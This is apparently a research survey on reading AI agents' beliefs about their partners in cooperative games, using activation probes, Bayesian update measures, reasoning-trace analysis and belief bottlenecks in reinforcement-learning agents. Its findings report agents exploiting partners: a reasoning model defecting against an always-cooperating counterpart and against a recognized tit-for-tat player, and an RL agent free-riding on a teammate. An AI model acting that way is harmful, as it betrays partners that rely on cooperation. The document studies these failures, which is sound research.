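In the matrix games where the opponent's strategy was decoded, the earlier moves on both sides came from random strategies, and the model chose only the next move. This gave the model varied evidence about its opponent. An agent that plays the whole game itself may see much less varied evidence, for example when both players defect for many rounds.

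### Inferences that take two steps

In another set of matrix games, the prompt described two types of opponent, and the model had to infer which type it faced. In the simplest version, one type might play A 28% of the time and the other 63%, so the model only had to estimate how often its opponent played A and pick the type with the closer rate. Probes on the larger models identified the right type with accuracy above 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

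A second version divided the rounds into blue and red. One type might play A in 50% of blue rounds and 82% of red ones, and the other in 80% of blue rounds and 5% of red ones. The model had to estimate two frequencies and compare both with the descriptions. Accuracy fell below 0.65. In a third version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play and then compare those predictions with the moves. Accuracy stayed low or fell further, in some cases almost to chance.

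The descriptions in the three versions also differed in other ways, so the number of steps may not explain the whole decline. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in writing, they identified the type more accurately in the second version than in the first, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to be the cause. Sobotka and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network, and its accuracy fell in the same way, so the information was probably missing from the activations rather than stored in a form that a linear probe could not read.

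Two-step inferences matter for cooperation because recognizing a reciprocator requires one. If an agent cooperates in a random half of its rounds against tit for tat, its counterpart will also cooperate about half the time. To an agent that only counts those moves, the counterpart will look like the random program from the first section, against which defecting is best. To recognize tit for tat, the agent has to count the counterpart's moves separately depending on whether the agent itself had just cooperated or defected, just as the model had to separate blue rounds from red ones. An agent that doesn't may exploit a partner that would have rewarded cooperation. Sobotka and colleagues did not test reciprocating opponents, so this is a prediction from their results.

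### First and latest moves

Sobotka and colleagues tested which of the opponent's past moves were easiest to recover from Llama's activations in round 15 of the matrix games. They trained a separate probe to predict the opponent's move in each earlier round. The probes for the first and latest rounds became almost perfect after only about 20 passes through the training data, while those for the middle rounds took longer. The opponent's first move also accounted for more of the variation in the activations than the opponent's type did.

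These opponents played each action with a fixed probability, so the order of their moves carried no information about them, and a good estimate would weight every round equally. But when an opponent changes its strategy, its recent moves deserve more weight, so remembering them well can be useful.

If an agent relies most on the moves that are easiest to decode, an early defection could damage cooperation for a long time. Suppose a counterpart defects in round 1, perhaps by mistake, and cooperates in the next 13 rounds. An agent that starts out treating every cooperation rate as equally likely, and weighs all the moves equally, should expect cooperation with probability (13 + 1)/(14 + 2) = 0.875. A second agent that starts the same way but counts the first move five times should expect it with probability (13 + 1)/(18 + 2) = 0.70. In a stag hunt where cooperating is the better choice only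 if this probability is above 0.8, only the first agent would cooperate.

The same weakness could make an agent easy to exploit. A counterpart could cooperate at the start, defect in the middle rounds and cooperate again towards the end. The experiment doesn't establish that this would work on Llama, because it measured how quickly a probe could learn to read each move, not how much each move affected Llama's choice.

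### Whether beliefs change by the right amount

An agent's belief should also change correctly as new evidence arrives. Suppose a counterpart is of type *z* or type *z′*, and its next action is *a*. According to Bayes' rule:

P(*z* | *a*) / P(*z′* | *a*) = [P(*a* | *z*) / P(*a* | *z′*)] × [P(*z*) / P(*z′*)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the action was under one type than the other. In logarithms this becomes an addition, so the right change does not depend on what the agent believed before:

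Expected update = log [P(*a* | *z*) / P(*a* | *z′*)]

Observed update = log [*b*ₜ(*z*) / *b*ₜ(*z′*)] − log [*b*ₜ₋₁(*z*) / *b*ₜ₋₁(*z′*)]

Here *b*ₜ is the agent's stated or decoded belief after round *t*. The Bayesian coherence coefficient, or BCC, is the correlation between the observed and expected updates over many cases:

BCC = correlation(observed updates, expected updates)

A BCC of 1 means the observed updates rise and fall in exact proportion to the expected ones, and a BCC of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

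For example, suppose A means "cooperate" and the counterpart is one of the two types that play A 28% and 63% of the time. An agent starts out thinking both types equally likely, and then the counterpart cooperates. The expected update toward the more cooperative type is log(0.63/0.28) = 0.81, using natural logarithms, which should raise the agent's belief in that type from 0.50 to 0.69. If the belief rises only to 0.60, the observed update is log(0.60/0.40) − log(0.50/0.50) = 0.41, about half the expected update.

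An agent that always updates by exactly half the correct amount still has a BCC of 1, because correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. Researchers therefore also report the slope of the line that best predicts observed updates from expected ones. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means they are too small.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the BCC to study questions such as how evidence about someone's taste in novels changes a model's guess about their favourite author. Imran and colleagues treated the probabilities that models assigned to words as beliefs, though they note that these may not be the beliefs that guide a model's actions. Larger models generally had a higher BCC, but every model updated too little. In ten models with up to about 15 billion parameters,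 the slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48.

Sobotka and colleagues applied the measure to decoded beliefs throughout each game. In the early rounds, decoded beliefs had a much higher BCC than stated ones, and Llama's slope in the matrix games was close to 1. The BCC of decoded beliefs then fell below half its initial value, by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope also fell below 1, which means that it still reacted to new moves in the right direction, but increasingly too little.

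Some of the decline may come from the probe, because one type may be almost certain late in a game, and a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 greatly changes its log-odds. But the BCC of stated beliefs, which doesn't use a probe, also fell. The matrix games provide the clearest evidence because the prompt gives the exact probability of each action for both types. In the other games, the experimenters had to calculate the expected update from the model's own predictions of how a player would act with each card or role, so the BCC measures only whether the model's updates are consistent with those predictions.

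Small updates make it harder to repair cooperation. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to its counterpart being the more cooperative type, and will cooperate once this reaches 0.8. The counterpart has to cooperate four times in a row if the agent updates correctly, and seven times if the updates are half that size. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the counterpart loses a point each time, so it may give up before the agent responds. An agent that updates too little will also be slow to notice that a reliable partner has begun to exploit it.

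Updating too much can be just as harmful. During a run of mutual defection, tit for tat and always defect both defect every round, so the expected update between them is log 1, or zero. An agent that remembers the whole game should not become surer that its partner always defects.

Another approach is to decode how a belief changes. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studied models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant that learns a user's preferences about flights. It subtracted the activations after one round of feedback from those after the next, and trained probes on the differences to predict how the assistant's belief had changed. The decoded changes were consistent with the assistant's, but the probe results don't show whether the models used these beliefs in their predictions.

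### Models whose activations are unavailable

Outsiders can't apply these methods to most commercial models, because the providers return text but not activations. Sobotka and colleagues could therefore test only the stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The BCC of all three fell as the games went on, but it fell more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered. Only someone with internal access could find out whether the models' activations contained better beliefs than their answers.

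Developers of closed models can record the models' activations, and could do so for an outside investigator after an incident. Without their help, the investigator can replay the same game with an open-weight model and decode that model's belief. If the open-weight model recognizes tit for tat, the game's history contained enough information to identify the strategy. But the closed model may have interpreted that history differently, so its belief remains unknown.

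## Following a belief through a reasoning trace

The model in the tit-for-tat example from the first section wrote out its reasoning before each move. One belief reading per round shows what the model concluded, but not what changed its belief during that reasoning, so Tirapongprasert and colleagues tracked the belief sentence by sentence. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, play 50 games against each of the five fixed strategies. They prompted it to choose the action that best served its long-run interest, without naming the game or the counterpart's strategy.

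### Asking after every sentence

The experimenters cut each trace after its first sentence, closed the reasoning and asked a multiple-choice question, then repeated this after the second sentence, the third and so on. In one version they asked which of the five strategies the counterpart was playing, and in another they asked for the next move. They read the probabilities the model gave to the option letters as the next token, rather than letting it write an answer. The questions never entered the original trace, so they could not affect the move the model made.

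In round 14 of one game against a counterpart playing "always cooperate", the model spent ten sentences restating the prompt, and its belief hardly moved. The probability of "always cooperate" began to rise when the model noted that its counterpart had cooperated in almost all rounds. The probability then rose and fell while the model reread the history several times, and settled at about the 34th sentence. The model decided to defect as few as five sentences later.

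Across all 250 games, the belief settled after a median of 29% of the trace against the program that always defects and 40% against the one that always cooperates. It took until 67% against the random program, 82% against grim trigger and 88% against tit for tat. The chosen action didn't settle until about 98%. For every counterpart, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than changes in action predicted later changes in belief. This is consistent with the belief guiding the action, but the same sentences in the trace could have changed both.

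The late decision is notable because models often fix their answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, as *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found. In *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), early commitment happened mostly on easy quiz questions, while on hard ones the answer emerged gradually along with the written reasoning. The prisoner's dilemma traces look more like those for the hard questions.

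However, interrupting a model to force an answer may not reveal everything it has worked out. Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with probes on the activations in several small DeepSeek models, including this one. As the reasoning progressed, the probes became better at predicting the model's final answer, but the forced answers did not. The model may therefore have settled on its move earlier than 98% suggests. A probe has to combine activations from many tokens, since linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance.

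### Deleting sentences

To find out which sentences mattered, Tirapongprasert and colleagues removed them one at a time. They ran the model over the full trace, then over the trace without sentence *i*, and compared its predictions for each token of every later sentence *j*. If *P* is the model's distribution over the next token with the full trace and *Q* is its distribution without sentence *i*, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

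KL(*P*, *Q*) = sum over all tokens *x* of *P*(*x*) × log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

They averaged this over the tokens of sentence *j*. Neighbouring sentences tend to affect each other most, so the experimenters counted *j* as dependent on *i* only if the effect was at least eight times the average for sentences the same distance apart.

In most traces, the agent reviewed the history, formed and checked a guess about its counterpart, and calculated payoffs. Against counterparts that always cooperated or always defected, about 31% of the sentences were about identifying the counterpart. Against the others, that share was half as large, and by the late rounds about 50% of the reasoning was backtracking and reciting past moves. The payoff calculation came late and was often rushed.

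One weakness of deletion is that the rest of the trace stays as the model wrote it. Without the deleted sentence, the model might have written something quite different, or made the same point a little later. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, dealt with this by having the same 14B model write 100 new continuations from each point in its solutions to mathematics problems. With forced answers, calculations seemed to matter most, but with new continuations, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more because they determined which calculations the model went on to do. An investigator who suspects that one sentence turned a model against its partner can generate new continuations from just before that sentence and count how often the model still defects.

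### Words the model is poised to say

The trace may also leave out ideas that affect the decision. To look for them, the experimenters used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026. A language model produces words by multiplying its final activations by a fixed matrix, *W*, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* directly to the activations of an earlier layer. But as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, an earlier layer may store a concept in a different direction from the final one. The Jacobian lens corrects for this before applying *W*:

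*J*ₗ = average over prompts, *t* and *t′* ≥ *t* of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ *h*))

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the list of activations at layer *l* and token *t*. The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that gives how much each final activation changes when one activation at layer *l* changes slightly. For this model it is 5,120 by 5,120. Multiplying *h* by the average Jacobian estimates what *h* contributes to the final layer. The "norm" step then rescales the result as the model would, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Fitting the lens requires ordinary text but no labelled examples.

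Because the average includes later tokens, a word can rank highly long before the model writes it, or even if the model never does. The output therefore shows what the model could put into words, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) cautions against treating it as a prediction of the next word.

In round 17 of a game against tit for tat, the model briefly considered the right strategy, then reasoned that its counterpart might be trying to punish or exploit it, and defected. "Exploit" and related words appeared in the lens 605 tokens before the first of them appeared in the trace. Across all the games, words for exploitation were among the lens's top 20 candidates but absent from the trace in 73.9% of rounds. The same was true of words for punishment in 70.6% of rounds and words for reciprocity in only 2.4%, though the name "tit for tat" itself contains two of the reciprocity words.

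These percentages need a baseline, because even unrelated words may turn up somewhere in a long trace with thousands of tokens and 20 candidates for each. Differences between counterparts are more informative. Words about exploitation appeared in 25.4% of trace segments against the random program and 22.7% against always cooperate, but in only 13.9% against always defect. The lens doesn't show who would exploit whom, but the first two programs are the easiest to exploit, so the words may often reflect the model's opportunity to exploit its counterpart rather than a fear of being exploited.

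Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) also raise doubts about the lens itself in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They point out that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. They also show that the lens favours concepts whose effects grow from layer to layer, persist across tokens and stay the same across contexts, so it could miss a concept that matters only in a particular situation. A LessWrong post, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, found that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at 33 of 34 layers, though the GPT-2 models it tested are small and old.

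The choice of layer matters too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses layers between 38% and 92% of the way through a model, or roughly layers 18 to 44 here. The round 17 readings came from layers 8, 24 and 44, so those from layer 8, which is outside that range, should be given less weight.

### How the model lost the right answer

The first section described how the model increasingly mistook tit for tat for always defect as mutual defections filled the ten-round history. Its average belief doesn't show the growing split between games where it was confident that it faced tit for tat and games where it had ruled this out.

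In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had reached the right one earlier in the same trace. In round 10 of one game, the probability of tit for tat rose to nearly 1 twice, collapsing each time. It returned to 1 at about the 50th sentence and stayed there until the 67th, where the model came across its own defection in round 3. By the 75th sentence, the probability of tit for tat was close to zero and the probability of defecting had begun to climb.

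Wavering alone could produce that figure, so it does not show that the reasoning destroyed a correct belief. Suppose a model can't decide between two strategies and picks one at random each time it rereads the history. If it does so four times before its final answer, then 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, of its wrong final answers will follow at least one right one. Real readings are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates the risk. It would help to compare the figure with how often the model reached the right answer after holding a wrong one.

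Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that expressions of confusion became rarer in later rounds, whether or not the model's belief was correct. Once the model had settled on a wrong answer, it rarely reconsidered it.

### Does the wrong belief explain the defection?

An obvious explanation is that reasoning led the model to a wrong belief about tit for tat, which then led it to defect. The averages before and after reasoning don't fully support this:

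| Counterpart | Correct identification, before | After | Probability of the best action, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 0.493 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.352 |
| Grim trigger | 0.097 | 0.207 | 0.407 | 0.879 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.261 | 0.320 | 0.868 |
| Always defect | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.342 | 0.936 |
| Always cooperate | 0.017 | 0.878 | 0.271 | 0.833 |

Against tit for tat, reasoning barely changed identification accuracy, which was 0.493 before and 0.514 after. But the probability of cooperating, the best action, fell by about half, from 0.713 to 0.352. This suggests that reasoning reduced cooperation in some way other than by making the belief less accurate.

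The other rows suggest a more general cause. Defecting was the best action against the always cooperate, always defect and random strategies, and reasoning raised its probability by 0.55 to 0.59. Against tit for tat, the probability of defection rose by only 0.36. The model apparently started out inclined to cooperate with every opponent and shifted towards defecting against all of them as it reasoned. Recognizing tit for tat in some rounds may have limited this shift.

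The model often defected even when it correctly identified its partner's strategy as tit for tat, which would have rewarded cooperation. It identified tit for tat in 51.4% of rounds, and its average probability of cooperating over all rounds was 35.2%. Even if it had cooperated only in the rounds where its belief was right, it would have cooperated in those rounds with a probability of at most 0.352/0.514, or about 0.68. So it defected in them with a probability of at least about 0.32. This suggests a belief-action gap, or a preference for something other than its own points.

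The model was still more likely to defect in rounds where it misidentified tit for tat. The starting accuracy of 0.493 may overstate how well it could identify strategies, since before reasoning it almost never recognized always cooperate, random or grim trigger. It may have answered "tit for tat" or "always defect" out of habit. If so, reasoning could have replaced lucky guesses with real inferences in some rounds and with mistakes in others, leaving average accuracy unchanged.

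Reasoning can reduce cooperation even where beliefs about a counterpart's strategy are irrelevant. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o play a single round of a four-player game in which each player could contribute points to a common pot. The pot was doubled and split equally among the players, so a player got back only half of each point they contributed, whatever the others did. GPT-4o contributed less often with more reasoning steps.

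This is not true of every reasoning model, though. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* that, in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Older models that did not reason before acting cooperated with the generous partners 74.4% of the time. The two generations differ in many ways besides reasoning, and the generous partners were quicker to forgive than tit for tat, but the results show that reasoning need not lead to indiscriminate defection.

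### What ten rounds of mutual defection can show

Before calling the model's belief irrational, an investigator should work out what the history justified. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a strategy *s* after a history *H*:

P(*s* | *H*) = *L*(*H* | *s*) P(*s*) / sum over all strategies *s′* of *L*(*H* | *s′*) P(*s′*)

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses the standard version, in which the likelihood *L*(*H* | *s*) is the product of the probabilities that *s* gives to each of the counterpart's moves. Suppose the model has a record of ten rounds of mutual defection and of its own defection in the round before them. It initially assigns each of the five strategies a probability of 0.2.

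| Strategy | Probability of each defection | Likelihood of all ten | Justified belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Grim trigger, already fired | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ten rounds practically rule out the last two strategies but don't distinguish between the first three, and a hundred such rounds wouldn't either. Romero and Rosokha (2023) found that human players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma move over time towards tit for tat, grim trigger and always defect, so this confusion is likely to arise outside the experiment too.

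The short history makes the opponent's strategy even harder to identify. Tit for tat cooperates in round 1, which rules out always defect for as long as the model can see that round. If the model defects from the start, a perfect reasoner would soon divide its belief about equally between tit for tat and grim trigger. From round 12 on, the prompt no longer includes the opening move, so always defect becomes possible again and the justified belief in tit for tat falls from about 0.5 to 0.33. It falls somewhat further if the reasoner doesn't know what it did just before the visible rounds. Part of the decline in the model's own belief, from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, may therefore be a reasonable response to missing evidence. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that several strategies can fit the same ten rounds, and that a low probability for the true one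 is not always an error.

Such a history cannot justify near-certainty that the counterpart always defects. The round-10 example is different because the model could still see the whole game, including the opening cooperation. An investigator can separate these cases by scoring the model's belief in each round against the belief that the visible history justified.

The model could have learned more about its counterpart by cooperating once. If the counterpart then cooperated in the next round, the justified belief in tit for tat would rise from 0.33 to more than 0.99. Suppose the model cooperates once, defects in the next round while it sees how the counterpart responds, and returns to cooperation for good only if the counterpart cooperated. With a 70% chance of each further round, and compared with defecting forever, this plan loses one point against a constant defector and gains about 3.6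 points against tit for tat. If the probability of tit for tat is one-third, the expected gain is 3.6/3 − 2/3, or about half a point. A selfish agent with the justified belief should therefore have tried this plan.

As early as 1997, Carmel and Markovitch found in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* that exploring a rival's behaviour significantly improved an agent's results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Albrecht and colleagues note that an agent that plans far enough ahead needs no separate rule telling it to explore, because its calculation already includes the value of what each action might reveal. Some newer language models write out this kind of reasoning. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 justified cooperating with a partner of bad reputation by writing that it would lose one point if betrayed and could switch back in the next round. Such an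 explanation may not describe how the model reached its choice.

Prompting a model stuck in mutual defection to test its counterpart may therefore fix the problem, as may giving it a longer history. Telling it to reason more carefully about the same ten rounds would not help it identify tit for tat.

### When a correct belief ends cooperation

When its opponent always cooperated, the model became better at recognizing this strategy and almost stopped cooperating. The average probability it gave to the correct strategy rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the next ten and 1.0 in the last ten. Its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.92 and then 0.98.

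In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected in the remaining 23. It earned 136 points and its counterpart earned 21, for a total of 157. Full cooperation would have earned them 90 each, or 180 in total. By total points, cooperation failed because the model used an accurate belief about its counterpart to exploit it. The model's instructions were to serve its own long-run interest, so it was also doing as instructed. Making the model's beliefs more accurate, and changing nothing else, would have made the exploitation start sooner.

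These results come from one fairly small model, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way. The model's counterparts also followed fixed rules. If the counterpart were another language model, it might change its strategy when misjudged, and a question with five fixed options might then have no right answer. The experimenters deleted sentences but did not change the belief in the activations to see whether the model would cooperate again. They suggest removing concepts such as exploitation at the point where the belief settles, a form of the steering experiments described in a later section.

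## Reading beliefs in agents trained by reinforcement learning

Many agents that need to cooperate, such as robots and the players in simulated team games, cannot answer questions in words. In reinforcement learning, a neural network starts with random weights and tries out actions, and training adjusts the weights to increase the reward it earns. The resulting networks are often small, so an investigator can record every activation, replay a situation thousands of times, swap one partner for another, or retrain the agent with a single change.

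An agent that always trains with the same partners can learn habits that suit them, and may never need to work out what a partner is doing. If it then fails with a new partner, it may have no belief about that partner to read.

### Decoding a partner's goal

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat surface. The agents received more reward when each landmark had an agent nearby and less when they collided, so they had to split up. Each agent saw its own velocity and the positions of the landmarks and agents, but not where the others were heading. Its network had two hidden layers and no memory, so it could judge the others only by their current positions.

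After 100,000 training games, the experimenters recorded 4,000 more, each 25 steps long. For each step, they trained a linear probe on one agent's activations to predict which landmark another agent would end up covering. They kept a quarter of the games for testing.

At first the probes did suspiciously well because the agents had developed favourite landmarks. In 99% of the games where the team covered all three landmarks, the same agent went to landmark 3, so a probe could predict that agent's goal by always answering "landmark 3". The experimenters trained new agents and shuffled their order at the start of every game, which kept them from relying on fixed assumptions about who would go where.

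With these agents, probes on the first hidden layer were right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Probes on the raw observations and on the second hidden layer did worse. The first layer computes its activations from the observations, so it can't contain new information, but it put the existing information into a form that a linear probe could read more easily.

But random guessing is too low a baseline. The agents try to cover different landmarks, so an agent that knows only its own destination can rule out that landmark for each partner and guess right about half the time. The 50% to 70% range also seems to include predictions of the agent's own destination, which were generally more accurate. The lower scores may reflect the agent's own plan rather than a belief about a particular partner.

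Matiisen and colleagues then took single agents from the original training, which did not use shuffling, and paired each with two simple programs that each always went to its own fixed landmark. The trained agent only had to cover the third. The table shows how often the team covered all three landmarks in one training run, and the other runs followed a similar pattern.

| Trained agent | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
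|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

With their usual partners, the agents succeeded in 48% of games. Agent 3 did better than that when its favourite landmark was free and almost always failed otherwise. It may have wrongly expected the program at landmark 3 to leave, or gone there regardless of what the others did. The probe results come only from games between trained agents, so they can't distinguish these explanations. Shuffling the agents during training largely removed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. Training several different agents for each position improved results with familiar partners but did not have this effect.

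### A small worked example

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) describes a simpler experiment. It is one researcher's blog post, but it clearly shows how a decoded belief can develop during a game. Two agents start at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid and must reach goals at the ends of three corridors. Each agent knows its own goal but never sees its partner's, and both lose reward if they collide at the entrance to a corridor. Unlike the agents in the landmark task, these have a memory, so they can gather evidence over several steps.

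Cao trained linear probes on one agent's memory to predict which of three corridors its partner would choose. The probes were scored by macro F1, which counts both missed and false predictions and averages over the corridors. The score was 0.344 at the start, about what guessing would give, and 0.903 by step five, so the partner's goal was easy to decode after a few moves. By then, however, the partner may have been standing in or near its corridor, and the post does not compare the result with a probe on the partner's visible position. A later section describes a failed attempt to change the agent's behaviour through the decoded belief.

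Cao also points out a problem with using the same network for both agents. An agent can't infer its partner's goal from the shared weights alone, because the goal changes from game to game while the weights stay the same. But two copies of a network also have the same habits, so an agent might predict its partner only because the partner moves exactly as it would, and might misread a partner with different habits. Cao plans to train the agents separately, which would make it possible to test this.

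In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training an agent with many separate partners. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. The partners differed in how fast they were at each of two jobs, and the agent decided which job its partner did. The training did not explicitly reward the agent for learning about its partner.

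The experimenters trained probes to decode each partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of a game the probes did no better than probes trained on random data, but they improved as the agent watched its partner work. They were most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs, and much less accurate for agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign jobs. So when a probe finds nothing, the reason may be that the agent never had a use for the belief, rather than that the investigator looked in the wrong place.

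### Making the agent act through named facts

A developer can build the readout into the agent instead of searching a finished network for a belief. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) does this with concept bottleneck policies. The first part of the network estimates a list of named facts, such as a teammate's position and the direction it is facing. The second part chooses an action using only these estimates, so information about a teammate can affect the action only through the list.

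Training combines two goals:

*L* = *L*(reward) + λ × *L*(facts)

The first term improves the agent's play, and the second penalizes wrong estimates. λ sets how much accuracy counts. The simulator supplies the facts during training, but afterwards the agent has to rely on its own estimates. If two agents collide, an investigator can compare each agent's estimate of the other's position with the truth and see which one was wrong.

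With this design, the investigator can also directly test which estimates the agent uses by overwriting one or more with a fixed value, letting the game continue, and measuring how much reward the team loses.

Grupen trained ten such policies on a cooking game. In one kitchen, each side had its own ingredients, pots and bowls, so the agents could either share the work or each cook alone. One team coordinated, with one agent fetching tomatoes while the other delivered soup. Overwriting these agents' estimates about each other made their reward collapse. Another team could also do the job, but its agents each cooked on their own side without coordinating, and the same change did not lower their reward.

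When Grupen overwrote the facts one at a time, performance fell only when the fact was the teammate's orientation. An unusual value might have disrupted the network because it had not been trained on such inputs, so Grupen also tried values typical for that teammate, and performance still fell. New agents trained without the orientation fact came to depend on whether their teammate was carrying soup. The agents apparently relied on one narrow signal, which would make them vulnerable to a partner that behaved a little differently.

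Overwriting an agent's estimates of its own position and orientation can expose a "lazy" agent, meaning one that adds nothing to the team's reward. If the agent is doing useful work, the overwrite should lower that reward. The reward fell sharply when both agents contributed, and slightly when one did most of the work in a shared space. When one agent never moved, overwriting its estimates made no difference. The test identifies the agent that isn't contributing, but not the reason. That agent might have learned that its partner would do everything, or it might never have learned to cook.

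A drop in reward can also be misleading. In Clean Up, a social dilemma, agents earn reward by picking apples, but apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Overwriting some of agent 1's estimates also affected agent 2's reward, which made the two appear to be coordinating. Grupen then compared the effects of every possible change and linked those with similar outcomes. This showed that agent 1 was relying on agent 4, which cleaned the river. Agent 1 used agent 4's orientation and the nearest pollution to decide when to go and pick the new apples. Without either estimate, agent 1 bumped into agent 2, which was just in the way. Agent 1 had been using accurate information about agent 4 to free-ride on its cleaning.

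### What the bottleneck costs

In Grupen's experiments, agents with a bottleneck earned about as much reward as ordinary ones when λ was 0.5 or less. Performance fell when λ was above 0.75, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero in all but the simplest environment, because training for accurate facts outweighed training for reward.

The estimates can also carry information beyond the quantities they are named for. Grupen tested for this in Clean Up by replacing every estimate with the true value, which should not hurt an agent unless it was relying on extra information in its estimates. Reward fell slightly, so the estimates did carry some extra information, but apparently not much.

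A bottleneck can even improve performance if the developer chooses the right facts. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained defenders in a game of tag to keep attackers away from a goal. The attackers swept in from the left or the right, or moved at random, and their strategy was one of the facts the defenders had to identify. In simulated games with two players on each side, defenders with a full bottleneck won 83% of the time, compared with 19% for ordinary defenders.

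On real robots, which moved differently from the simulated ones, the bottleneck defenders won only 25% of games. The experimenters then supplied the correct value of some or all of the facts during play:

| Facts corrected | Games won by the defenders |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Tagging range, strategy and whom to pursue | 20% |
| Opponents' positions and orientations | 80% |
| Everything except strategy | 60% |
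| Everything | 95% |

Each policy played only 20 real games, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, the jump from 25% to 95% shows that the defenders could act well on correct information, and that wrong beliefs about the opponents, mainly about their positions, caused most of the losses. The ordinary defenders won 35% of the real games, more than the uncorrected bottleneck defenders. They had learned to drive in circles and tag constantly whatever their opponents did, so wrong beliefs about the opponents could not make them play worse.

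Because developers can't always list every fact an agent needs, Zabounidis and colleagues also tried a "soft" bottleneck, which adds a channel for information outside the list. Agents with this bottleneck won 51% of the two-against-two games in simulation but only 10% on real robots. Correcting the agents' facts on the robots didn't help, partly because the list left out positions and orientations.

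An extra channel also lets the agent bypass the named facts. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by training the channel to share as little information as possible with the beliefs on the list. They also rewarded agents for correctly predicting each other's beliefs. In a simple deception game, a team hiding a target from an adversary scored an average of 1.89 with no beliefs built in, 2.21 with beliefs about the game, and 2.76 when the team also earned reward for predicting others' beliefs. These are preliminary results from one task, but such a design would let an investigator directly read what one agent thinks another believes.

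### Inferring hidden cards in Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They have to play cards in the right order, and can tell each other only a card's colour or number. Good players therefore give hints a second meaning. For example, a team might agree that a hint about green also means "your rightmost card is safe to play". A partner who uses yellow for that message will misunderstand the green hint.

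Such conventions can make skilled agents fail together. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) used 13 agents from separate runs of the same training method. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but only 6.26 when playing with each other. A second group of 12 agents, trained to avoid arbitrary conventions, scored 23.1 with copies of themselves and 16.88 with each other.

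To find out what the hints conveyed, the experimenters trained a separate network on recorded games to predict a player's hidden cards from what that player observed. They compared its predictions with a "grounded" belief, which uses only the rules and the literal content of the hints. If the network predicts the cards better, the players' actions must carry information beyond the hints' literal content.

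The experimenters trained some of these networks on the games of one agent and others on the games of six or twelve, then tested them all on an agent left out of the training. The networks trained on several agents predicted the cards almost as well as a network trained on the test agent's own games. They had learned something about conventions in general, rather than just memorizing those of particular agents.

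The network's predictions also suggest what the hints mean. For the first group, the network was better at predicting whether a card could be played or thrown away when the test agent also played well with one of the training agents. This pattern was less clear for predictions of the exact card. Muglich and colleagues conclude that the first group's conventions are mostly for telling a partner what to do with a card, while the second group's help identify the card itself. This evidence is indirect because it is a correlation across a small number of agents.

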